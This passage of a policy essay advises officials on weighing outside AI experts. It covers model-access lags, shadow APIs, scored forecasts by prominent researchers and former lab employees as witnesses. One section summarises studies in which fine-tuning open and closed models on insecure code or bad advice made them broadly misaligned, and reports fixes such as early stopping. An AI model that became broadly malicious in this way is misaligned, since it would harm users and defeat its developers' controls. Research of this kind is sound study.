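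A lag of a few months can matter because progress can come in jumps. AISI says that two closed models tested in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had observed. A professor studying the best open-weight model that spring could have been up to date with the literature and still badly underestimated the danger. All these estimates of the lag also leave out models that companies keep to themselves.

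For safety research, differences in training may be a bigger problem than the lag in ability. Two models with the same benchmark scores can behave very differently if their developers trained them differently, as the wide range in Young's results suggests. An open-weight model that matches last spring's Claude in mathematics could still be either more or less honest about its reasoning, and benchmarks of ability don't measure that.

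### Results that change with the size of the model

Emergent misalignment is the best test so far of whether a finding carries over from one model to another, because so many groups have tried to reproduce it. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open-weight models, from 4 billion to 671 billion weights, on insecure code, training each one twice with different random settings. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and a Qwen model, both with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned both times. Three others became misaligned once.

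Larger models were generally more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity. A scientist whose computer could run only small models might therefore have tried the experiment, found no effect and wrongly told officials that there was no cause for concern.

All 12 models became misaligned, however, when trained on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code. The smallest model size at which the effect appears also differs between studies. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that in the Qwen2.5 family it appeared abruptly between 14 and 32 billion weights, far below 200 billion, and nearly vanished when fine-tuning could change the model in more ways. Turner and colleagues had already produced it at 14 billion weights with different data. So the effect itself generalized well across models, but its strength did not. Officials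 should be wary of any outside expert who quotes a rate from one model as if it applied to all of them.

Proposed fixes need the same caution. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models had learned an average of 93 per cent of the coding task before they became misaligned, so a developer could often avoid the problem by stopping the training early. OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't let customers do this, so the two university researchers slowed GPT-4o's learning instead. That removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 per cent of the skill, a useful result about a closed model. Early stopping didn't work nearly as well for medical advice, where misalignment appeared long before the model had finished learning.

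The quick repair that Wang and colleagues reported may be fragile too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues at the University of Maryland and Carnegie Mellon University trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen model alternately on bad and good financial advice. At first, 40 good examples seemed to cure the model's misalignment, and it then resisted a second round of bad ones. But the researchers noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. They studied only one model, and Wang and colleagues used different data, so this doesn't refute OpenAI's result, but it suggests that someone should check the answer lengths in OpenAI's data.

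None of these experiments fine-tuned a leading closed model from 2026. Outsiders can tell officials that narrow training on bad examples can make a model broadly malicious, and that this has happened in models from several developers. Only the company, or an evaluator with access, can test how easily it would happen to a model the company plans to release next month.

### Models that change behind the same name

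Experiments that use an API can be hard to repeat, because the company may have changed the model since. Companies often offer dated versions to help with this, and Schreiber and Goldstein specify that they used the GPT-4o of 6 August 2024. A paper that says only "GPT-4" is much less helpful. On Epoch AI's index, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 126.0 and the June 2023 version scores 121.8. The difference is about half the recent gap between open and closed models, but it may be partly noise, because the uncertainty ranges overlap.

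Even studies of open-weight models often score their results with a model available only through a company's API. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as their judge, and Schreiber and Goldstein used Claude Haiku 4.5. Once a company withdraws such a model, nobody can score new answers in exactly the same way. These judges are also far from perfect, and the correlation between GPT-5.4's scores and human raters' scores on 200 answers was about 0.6.

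Some researchers can't be sure which model they used. OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell access in China and several other countries, and their prices are high for a student, so some researchers use unofficial services that resell access to what they say are the official models. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call these services shadow APIs in *Real Money, Fake Models*. Their team, from the CISPA research centre in Germany and the University of Waterloo in Canada, found 17 of them in the code behind 187 research papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Of 92 papers whose published code used a language model through an API, all from two leading 2024 conferences, 21 used a shadow API.

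Zhang and colleagues then tested three of the services against the official ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84 per cent of questions on a medical exam correctly through Google, but only about 37 per cent through each of the three services. Some safety results were too high and others too low, and some harmfulness scores were nearly twice the official figure. Researchers who relied on such a service could wrongly report that Google's model is dangerous, or that it is safe.

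The team also used a fingerprinting method, which identifies a model from the way it answers certain questions. Of 24 models offered by the three services, 11 failed the check. Fingerprinting is probabilistic, so a failure doesn't prove that a service substituted a cheaper model. Zhang and colleagues don't extend these results to the other 14 services. They didn't try to reproduce any of the 187 papers, some of which may be sound. Others may be impossible to check now, because four of the services have closed.

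The problem is worst for scientists with the least money or official access, and readers can rarely detect it from the paper. Zhang and colleagues want authors to state which service they used and, where possible, to verify the model behind it. An official who plans to rely on a finding about a closed model can ask the researchers for both, and for the date of the version they tested.

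## How eminent academics' predictions about language models turned out

Officials who can't repeat an experiment can still use Goldman's track-record test, which checks whether a scientist's predictions came true. Critics like to quote the embarrassing predictions that several eminent academics have made about AI. A lack of access can't fully explain these mistakes, because Hinton was working for Google when he made his best-known one, and LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he made his.

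### Which predictions count

A prediction counts here if it is specific, checkable and tied to a date, which excludes many well-known statements. For example, in a 2022 podcast interview, LeCun said that some current methods, including to some extent reinforcement learning, would become "either obsolete or useless or easy" once machines could learn predictive models of the world. He gave no date, and almost any outcome would fit one of those words.

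It also matters whether a claim is about today's models or about every future model of the same kind. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) gave OpenAI's GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and let it continue. Its five attempts included seven, six, ten and five, but not eight. They wrote that the problem was "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text. They were right about GPT-2, but later models trained only to predict text could solve the problem.

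Other researchers often blur this distinction. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) describes a paper that cited Bender and Koller's argument as a reason to try a new training technique. The technique still used only text, so it couldn't have helped if the argument was sound.

A true claim about current models can also go out of date quickly. In early 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained in *Gaslighting and reality in AI* that ChatGPT still struggled with easy word problems. He was right at the time, but his complaint does not apply to the models of 2026.

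The table applies the rule to ten statements, including one by an insider, Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

| Who and when | Wording | Result by October 2026 | What people can still dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016 | "within five years deep learning is going to do better" than radiologists | Radiologists are more numerous than ever | Whether AI now reads scans better than they do |
| Bender and Koller, 2020 | Simple addition is beyond "any pure LM" | Wrong | Whether today's chatbots are "pure" language models |
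| Bender and Koller, 2020 | "a system trained only on form has a priori no way to learn meaning" | Impossible to score | What "meaning" is |
| LeCun, 2022 | "your GPT 5000 or whatever it is, it's never gonna learn about this" (that an object moves with the table under it) | Wrong about chatbots | Whether text alone would have been enough |
| Marcus, 2022 | In 2029 AI "will not be able to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen" | Open | How good the cook must be |
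| Marcus, 2023 | ChatGPT has a "lot of problems with easy word problems" | Right then, out of date now | Whether the underlying flaw remains |
| LeCun, 2023 | Language models are "exponentially diverging diffusion processes" | No deadline, but models now manage far longer tasks | How fast errors build up |
| Bengio, 2023 | Human-level AI could be "within a few years or decades" | Open | What counts as human-level |
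| Amodei, 2025 | In three to six months, "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | Late, even at his own company | Whose code to count, and how |
| LeCun, 2026 | No intelligence superior to ours in the next three years (a reporter's paraphrase) | Open until September 2029 | What counts as superior |

The forecast Bengio gave in his testimony to the US Senate covers such a wide range that it could hardly be proved wrong before the 2040s. Officials therefore have little in his record to check, though the range may be an honest description of what he knew.

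### Hinton and the radiologists

Hinton made his forecast at a machine-learning conference in Toronto in 2016, where he also said that "people should stop training radiologists now". The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that Bengio was also on stage and that nobody objected. Gans rightly judges the forecast separately from the advice.

The advice was bad. The Mayo Clinic has increased its radiology staff by 55 per cent since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The American College of Radiology expects the supply of radiologists to grow by 26 per cent over the next 30 years. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) puts the average American radiologist's salary at $571,000 in 2025.

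Hinton's forecast is harder to judge. In 2016 he called it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed up to ten, which puts the later deadline in 2026. Knowable Magazine credits him with being right, on the grounds that AI now matches or exceeds radiologists' performance. That seems generous, because reading images is only part of a radiologist's job. The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025) describes a Mayo radiologist who still has her job, although an AI tool she helped develop saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image.

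The Decoder reports that Hinton has since conceded that he focused too narrowly on image analysis and expected change too soon, though he thinks he got the direction right. He mostly misjudged hospitals rather than neural networks. His prediction is also the only statement in the table that isn't about language models or AI in general. He expected too much of the technology, whereas the other academics' clear mistakes came from expecting too little.

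### What a model can learn from text

Bender and Koller's main argument is a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages by underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it becomes good at predicting B's replies, then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus can manage small talk. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say such things. Then a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it can't help.

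Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them, so understanding a sentence means working out the intention from the words. The octopus has seen only the words, so it has no data from which to learn that relation, however many messages it reads. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear problem, one of its suggestions was to punch the bear and run to the store.

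Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, points out that language models have also learned to add, even small ones in an experiment he cites. He compares Bender and Koller's octopus to early astronomers, who couldn't touch the planets but worked out their motions by looking for the simplest theory that fitted their observations. Similarly, the simplest way for a model to predict text about bears might be to represent something about bears.

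Defenders of the octopus argument can reply that chatbots are no longer pure language models, since companies also train them on images and people's ratings. Bender and Koller accepted from the start that such extra information could supply some meaning. They even accepted that a large collection of computer code might do so, because programmers include tests that pair inputs with correct outputs, and a developer could equip the model to recognise those tests. But ordinary text is full of similar pairs, such as sums followed by their answers. If those also count as extra information, the argument applies to hardly any model built so far.

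Bender and Koller also considered a model that learned to translate accurately from separate texts in two languages. They wrote that one surprising consequence of their argument would be that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. No test of performance could refute their argument if any success can be explained this way. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that whether a model understands language depends on the theory of meaning. If meaning consists only of reference to things in the world, a model trained on text lacks it, but if meaning also includes what the philosopher Gottlob Frege called sense, the model may have some. Researchers continue to run experiments, including the tests with invented languages in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), but experiments can't settle a disagreement about a definition. Officials don't need to settle it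 to find out whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

LeCun made a riskier prediction in 2022 about a particular fact, that an object on a table moves when you push the table. He believed no text in the world explained this, so no model could learn it from text, however powerful it was. Anyone can now ask a chatbot what happens to the object and get the right answer.

*Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4* (2023) provided indirect evidence of the change soon afterwards. It used questions from an earlier psychology experiment about how an object's form and history affect what it can do. GPT-3 showed no sign of representing these causes, but GPT-4 did. LeCun can still say that newer models have learned from images as well as text. His example is also a poor test now, because people have repeated it online so often that it is in the training text.

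He may have been right that nobody had written the fact down, but he wrongly assumed that a model could learn only what some text stated outright. Models can apparently combine many descriptions of people moving furniture, spilling drinks and clearing tables to infer facts that no text states.

### Limits that fell within months

In 2020 Marcus published a list of GPT-2's mistakes, including its failure to count trophies on a table. He thought they showed that training on more text would not be enough. Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* later put the same questions to an advanced version of GPT-3, along with similar new ones in case OpenAI had added the answers by hand. The newer model did much better. OpenAI had given the blogger access, while Marcus said the company had refused him and he had to test its models through friends. A critic without direct access can easily publish failures that the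 company has already fixed.

Marcus's diagnosis has stayed the same throughout. He thinks language models lack world models, meaning internal accounts of how things unfold over time, and in 2023 he called this their central flaw. Whenever one problem is solved, he can point to others, but these are evidence for his view only if he says in advance which problems will survive. To his credit, he has sometimes done so. In May 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet on what AI would be unable to do in 2029, with specific tests such as the one about the cook.

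Scores on a test called ARC-AGI-3 show how quickly a claim about current models can become outdated. The test puts an AI system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September. If a professor had told legislators in April that the best models scored below 1 per cent, the claim would have been correct at the time but far too low by July.

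The foundation's September results also show how much a model's score depends on the software around it. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the foundation's like-for-like comparison, and 99.9 per cent on the same day with software that used OpenAI's own methods of managing the model's context. ARC Prize doesn't claim that either score makes Astra a general intelligence.

Language models' scores on hard mathematics also rose quickly. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the best score on FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, rose from 2 to 25 per cent within months of its release in November 2024. The best score on FrontierMath's hardest tier was about 5 per cent in July 2025. QbitAI reported that it had reached 97.6 per cent by September 2026, on a corrected and slightly smaller set of problems.

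### LeCun's argument that errors compound

LeCun's 2023 argument is more interesting than his example of the table, because it claims to show mathematically that language models can't be reliable over long answers. These models are autoregressive, which means that they produce one token at a time and base each token on the ones before. Let e be the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. Then the chance that an answer of n tokens is still correct at the end is:

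P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens is correct about 37 per cent of the time. At 1,000 tokens, roughly a page and a half, the chance is about one in 23,000. Since chatbots regularly write correct answers of that length, either e is much smaller than 0.01 or the formula leaves something out. The table below uses illustrative figures to show how the chance of a correct 1,000-token answer changes under different assumptions.

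| Assumption | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| Every token fails with probability 0.01 | 0.00004 |
| The model finds and corrects 90 per cent of its errors | 0.37 |
| The model finds and corrects 99 per cent of its errors | 0.90 |
| Only 20 of the tokens can ruin the answer | 0.82 |
| Errors still average 1 per cent, but they all fall in one answer in fifty | 0.98 |

The last row drops the assumption that errors are independent. If the model misunderstands one question in fifty and gets half the tokens in that answer wrong, and makes no mistakes in the other forty-nine, its average error rate is still 1 per cent, but 98 per cent of its answers are perfect. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) treats the formula as optimistic because one error makes the next more likely. That doesn't follow, because an answer with one error is already imperfect, whether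 or not more errors follow.

Error correction matters more in practice. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. This is reasonable if a model's first attempt is its final answer, but it poorly describes a model that writes a draft, finds a mistake and starts again, or that runs its code and reads the error message.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack the assumption that all tokens are equally risky. They divide an answer into k key tokens, such as factual claims and logical steps, and n − k others that are nearly certain once the context is clear:

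P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

This helps a great deal if the number of key tokens stops growing as answers get longer. If there are never more than 20 and each fails 1 per cent of the time, the chance of success is at least about 82 per cent at any length. But if one token in ten is always key, the chance still declines exponentially, though over answers ten times as long, and falls to 0.00004 at 10,000 tokens. Arbuzov and colleagues only hypothesise that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the answer, and they admit that nobody has measured all the quantities in their formula on a single test.

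LeCun was partly right, in that early errors do lead to later ones. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) examined how two models multiply large numbers. The last digit of a product should be easy to find because it depends only on the last digits of the numbers being multiplied. The models often got it wrong after writing the earlier digits themselves, but did better when the researchers supplied the correct earlier digits. This may be because a model that detects mistakes in the text so far continues in the same style.

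How strong this effect is over a long task remains uncertain. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model in which each step is (1 + c) times as likely to fail as the one before. If c were 0.01, the failure rate per step would nearly triple over 100 steps, but the paper doesn't estimate c. Other researchers treat the problem as real but fixable. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) assumes that a language model can't undo an early error by itself, and proposes training it to erase faulty steps.

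LeCun's conclusion doesn't follow even if his formula is right. He accepted that training could reduce e, the chance of an error at each token. An answer has an even chance of being correct at a length of about 0.69/e, which is 69 tokens if e is 0.01 and 6,900 if e is 0.0001. Beyond some length the model will probably fail, but only measurement can show what that length is.

METR has measured something close to this, which it calls a time horizon. It is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. At a 50 per cent success rate, METR's figures rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR later cut some recent values by up to 20 per cent, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Even so, these models were also autoregressive, and the limit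 rose by a factor of well over 200 in about three years.

Reliability is still a weakness. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a 2026 survey in which the baseline for the longest time horizon at 80 per cent success was only 1.5 hours. A company that needs an agent to succeed nearly every time would have to give it even shorter tasks or check its work.

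### Groups of experts, and an insider's miss

Asking many experts the same question before anyone knows the answer is more informative than picking out individual professors who were wrong, since those are easy to find. The Forecasting Research Institute does this with its regular panel. In one survey, the panel predicted the best AI score on a set of very hard programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress, though the problems change over time and later sets could be harder.

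Experts had underestimated AI before. In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict AI's scores on two tests, one in mathematics and one in general knowledge. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that the forecasters guessed too low and that AI experts guessed lower still. In mid-2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, machine-learning researchers thought AI was years away from writing a high-school history essay. A forecasting tournament that year compared specialists with superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. On the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both had underestimated AI.

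Experts have therefore mostly underestimated how well models would score on benchmarks, so a larger panel would not have corrected the error. Simply raising the forecasts would have, although the bias may not last.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date for human-level AI in surveys of researchers moved from 2061, in a study published in 2018, to 2047, in a 2023 survey. Researchers may have learned from recent progress. They may also be continuing an old habit of predicting that such AI is 15 to 25 years away, whatever the year.

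It is less clear that academics predict worse than people in industry. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the panel's early results, differences between computer scientists, industry professionals, economists and policy experts were statistically small. Most people in industry don't work with unreleased frontier models, so this is only weak evidence about those who do. But Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the warnings about imminent superintelligence from leaders of frontier companies.

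The panel's results need careful reading because some questions ask experts to predict one another's opinions. The average expert thought that 23 per cent of the panel would say in 2030 that AI most closely matched a scenario of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented this figure as the probability of rapid progress and changed the wording after critics objected, according to comments on its announcement.

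Insiders have erred in the other direction, by expecting change too soon. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months, or by September at the latest. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the company's merged code in May 2026. So eight months after the deadline, Amodei's forecast had not quite come true even at his own company, and most firms use AI less than Anthropic does. But Anthropic's figure had been in the low single digits before February 2025, so he was much closer than someone who expected little change.

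Anthropic's figure is self-reported, and the share of code that a model writes is not the same as the share of the work it does. An engineer may spend a day deciding what to build and then have Claude write all the code in an hour. Hinton's prediction about radiologists is a reminder that even an accurate forecast of what AI can do may be a poor guide to its effect on jobs.

### LeCun in autumn 2026

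LeCun has not changed his mind about language models. At Sciences Po in Paris on 16 September 2026, he said that they were very limited and "not a viable path" to intelligence like ours, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). He thinks machines need to learn how the physical world works and predict what will happen in it, and his company is trying to build machines that do. He set no deadline for his claim about language models. He also expects an intelligence superior to ours to emerge eventually, but not within three years.

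In Seoul on 12 October, LeCun said that current AI merely reproduces the knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development, as 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. His position in March 2025 seems to have been broader. According to a summary of Big Technology Podcast's *Why Can't AI Make Its Own Discoveries?* (2025), he argued that language models can only retrieve and repeat what they have absorbed, and so can't make scientific discoveries.

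Mathematics and software are a large exception, especially since AI research consists largely of writing and running code. They are also the fields in which a computer can most easily mark a model's answers during reinforcement learning. If that is why models do well in them, LeCun could be right about subjects such as history or management, where nobody can automate the marking. He would be wrong about any subject for which companies find a good automatic test, which might include parts of chemistry and engineering.

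LeCun's main claim is becoming harder to test because companies keep adding to their language models, which they already train on images and connect to other programs. If a company builds a system that includes a language model and is as capable as a person, LeCun could credit the other parts while his opponents credit the language model. To make the claim testable, he would have to specify now which additions would stop a system from counting as a language model.

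### Why famous mistakes are a biased sample

People are more likely to share a clip of a professor being spectacularly wrong than one of a professor correctly predicting that next year's model will be somewhat better. A scientist who makes 200 predictions and gets 90 per cent of them right has still made 20 mistakes that critics can collect. The table of ten statements is skewed in the same way, because it includes the ones that people argue about.

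Sceptics also look worse because a claim that AI will never do something can be proven false but not true. A list of "never" claims with known outcomes will therefore contain only failures, even if most such claims are true. Optimists who avoid dates don't have this problem, since a claim that AI will one day cure cancer can't be proven false.

A bad prediction about one subject doesn't cancel a good one about another. Hinton and LeCun backed neural networks for decades while most of their colleagues expected little from them, and that was probably the most important forecast anyone in the field has made. LeCun was wrong that language models would never learn from text that pushing a table also moves the object on it, but he may yet be right that robots need something other than a language model.

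The Forecasting Research Institute plans to survey its panel every month through 2028, which will eventually produce a large set of forecasts that nobody selected for being wrong. These forecasts may still not show whether access to unreleased models makes people better at predicting the next ones. Testing that would require professors and company staff to answer the same questions about models neither group had seen, and company staff would need their employer's permission to take part.

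## Former laboratory employees as outside experts

A researcher who has recently left a frontier company has seen unreleased models and no longer works for the people selling them, so she seems to offer officials both knowledge and independence. How much she knows depends on her former job and how long ago she left. She may also still hold shares in the company or be bound by contracts with it, which can make her less independent.

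### Five people who left

Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI. He had believed general AI was decades away, but Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, recalls that Hinton shortened this estimate and put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent. Hinton last saw Google's internal work before the company released its first Gemini model. He was 75 and already famous, so he probably had less to lose by resigning than a mid-career researcher would.

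Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI and left in April 2024, after losing confidence that the company would act responsibly. OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, which showed he was willing to lose shares that he said made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After Vox reported on these agreements in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares, so he may have lost nothing by refusing.

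Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. According to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026), he had spent three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI, where he was a core contributor to GPT-4o. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before he would have received any shares. He said he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owns OpenAI shares, which could lose value if governments slowed AI down, as he wants them to.

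Alex Turner was a research scientist at Google DeepMind until June 2026. He left because Google had signed a contract that let the Pentagon use its AI without binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) that he had no other job to go to and had turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team.

LeCun is a well-documented example of a former employee who is not alarmed about AI. He left Meta long after Hinton and Kokotajlo had left their companies, but by then a separate team was building Meta's main language models, so he may have seen less of them than people would expect from his title.

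Giving up money shows that someone is sincere, not that they are right, and LeCun seems just as sincere as Coxon. Some people who resign in protest don't stay independent for long. Jan Leike publicly criticized OpenAI's safety culture when he left in May 2024, and he now leads safety research at Anthropic.

### What one employee can see

Coxon knows a lot about pretraining but has less first-hand knowledge of how companies control a finished model. "Jacob is building the brain," a former colleague said in Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, explaining that other people then teach it how to behave. Coxon moved to safety research only a week before he resigned. He later told New York officials that nobody knows how to control any AI system yet, a claim mostly about his colleagues' field.

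One of those colleagues, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, backed him up. Hubinger put the risk at more than 10 per cent, while Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put it at 70 per cent without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. People with similar access can reach very different numbers, so access alone can't explain their forecasts.

Coxon rejects the word "whistleblower". He told Hindustan Times that he had revealed no company secrets and had only repeated in public what researchers say in private. His resignation is therefore evidence of what insiders believe, like the interviews with company researchers that Field, Douglas and Krueger conducted in 2025. Because he had worked at two rival companies, he could also compare them, which those interviews did not do. In his resignation posts, which Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu,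 ali je dao otkaz* reproduces in Croatian, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not fully taken in what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they felt trapped in a race because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly.

He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he worried that pressure would force it to do so later. That admission weakens his case against the company, which makes the rest of his account easier to believe.

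Turner's evidence is about how Google makes decisions. By his account, senior managers assured him that Google would not sign a contract for "all lawful use". He circulated a memo predicting that it would, and he wrote a 25-page alternative that proposed contract terms and a review body. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. They never gave him an assessment, and Google signed an "all lawful use" contract in April 2026.

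Parts of this story have outside support. Fortune (2026) quoted Turner's public objection to the contract while he still worked at Google, so he didn't invent his opposition afterwards. But *Why I left Google DeepMind* leaves out most private conversations, and Turner tells readers, "You can't verify my characterizations, so weight them accordingly." He also reports that Google had stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review, which counts against his case.

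Turner's account also raises doubts about trusting professors because they are independent. In February 2026 he asked Bengio to speak out against the Pentagon's pressure on AI companies, and Bengio's office declined without giving a reason. He also asked Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who has campaigned against autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Russell criticised the Pentagon from a conference stage but, according to Turner, never made the public statement he had agreed to try to make. Turner suspects that fear of the Trump administration was part of the reason. The essay gives only Turner's side, and he first asked two days before a deadline.

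Other former employees have described company culture. Mrinank Sharma, who built and led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote when he left in February 2026 that staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", according to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises*. That is too vague for an official to act on. Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher who left OpenAI in 2025, was frustrated by a growing reluctance to publish research critical of AI use, according to The American Bazaar. His complaint is more useful because someone who worked there may be able to list a few of the papers the company held back.

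### Contracts, shares and whistleblower law

Almost everyone who leaves a technology company remains bound to keep its trade secrets. When a former employee speaks in generalities, listeners can't tell whether she knows nothing specific or can't legally say what she knows. Non-disparagement agreements go further and forbid even criticism that reveals no secret. Agreements like the ones OpenAI used until 2024 also distort the evidence, because officials hear from the people who refused to sign and may not know how many others signed.

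Retained shares are a milder problem. A former employee with shares in a private company may need its permission to sell them, which is a reason to stay on good terms with it. Axios notes that most of the researchers who resigned from Google over safety had worked there for years and had presumably received their shares.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously, and Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed the letter. The signatories argued that company staff are among the few people who can hold the companies to account while government oversight is weak. Ordinary whistleblower laws give them little protection, because these laws mainly cover reports of illegal acts and many of the dangers they worry about involve nothing illegal.

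The signatories asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks and to support a culture of open criticism. They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. Their most controversial request was that companies not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. They accepted that companies could still protect trade secrets.

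California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier companies from punishing certain employees for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But the law protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and it doesn't protect posts on X. Coxon, a pretraining researcher, might not have been covered for most of his career.

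The EU's whistleblower directive protects former workers as well as current ones, and since August 2026 it has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would protect staff who report serious dangers to public safety even if the company has broken no law.

A bill sponsored by Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay after a reported violation, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. This could encourage people with a lot to lose to come forward. It would also give them a financial stake in the company's guilt, and it would pay nothing for a warning about something dangerous but legal.

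### Who leaves quietly

Officials mostly hear from former employees who left unhappy, because contented people rarely announce why they resigned. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and only alarmed ones resign publicly. Five could do so in a year whether 50 researchers were alarmed or 600. Officials can infer from these resignations that some people inside are worried, but almost nothing about how many.

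Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 with three colleagues to found a company. He said they wanted the fun and freedom of a start-up. Turner, who had spent months urging Dean to oppose the Pentagon contract, was glad to see him go but admits that no public information links the departure to the contract.

An open letter from July 2026 is better evidence that the worry extends beyond people who leave. Lichtenberg reports that more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and founders of Anthropic, signed the letter, which asked the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development. But people who sign letters are a selected group, as are people who resign. An anonymous survey of everyone who left the main companies in the past year, including those who went to start-ups or retired, would give officials a fairer picture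 than either the letter or the resignations.

### How inside knowledge ages

Knowledge of what models can do goes out of date quickly. Suppose the time horizon of the best models doubles every four months. Three doublings fit into a year, and 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, so a person who left a year ago last saw models with about one-eighth of today's time horizon. If the best internal model can now complete tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, the one she remembers could manage about two. In general, for a person who left *m* months ago, with a doubling time of *d* months:

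share of today's time horizon = 2^(−m/d)

METR's measurements of models from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview imply a doubling time of four and a half months or less. The table also gives figures for a longer doubling time of seven months, in case progress was uneven or the measurements exaggerate it.

| Former employee | Months since leaving, on 5 October 2026 | Share if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Share if it doubles every 7 months |
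|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | 1 | 84% | 91% |
| Turner | 4 | 50% | 67% |
| LeCun | 11 | 15% | 34% |
| Kokotajlo | 30 | 0.6% | 5% |
| Hinton | 41 | 0.08% | 1.7% |

These figures assume that everyone had seen the best models in existence when they left, which overstates LeCun's access. They also cover only what each person last saw inside a laboratory. Hinton can use the same released models as anyone else, so his knowledge isn't limited to the models of 2023.

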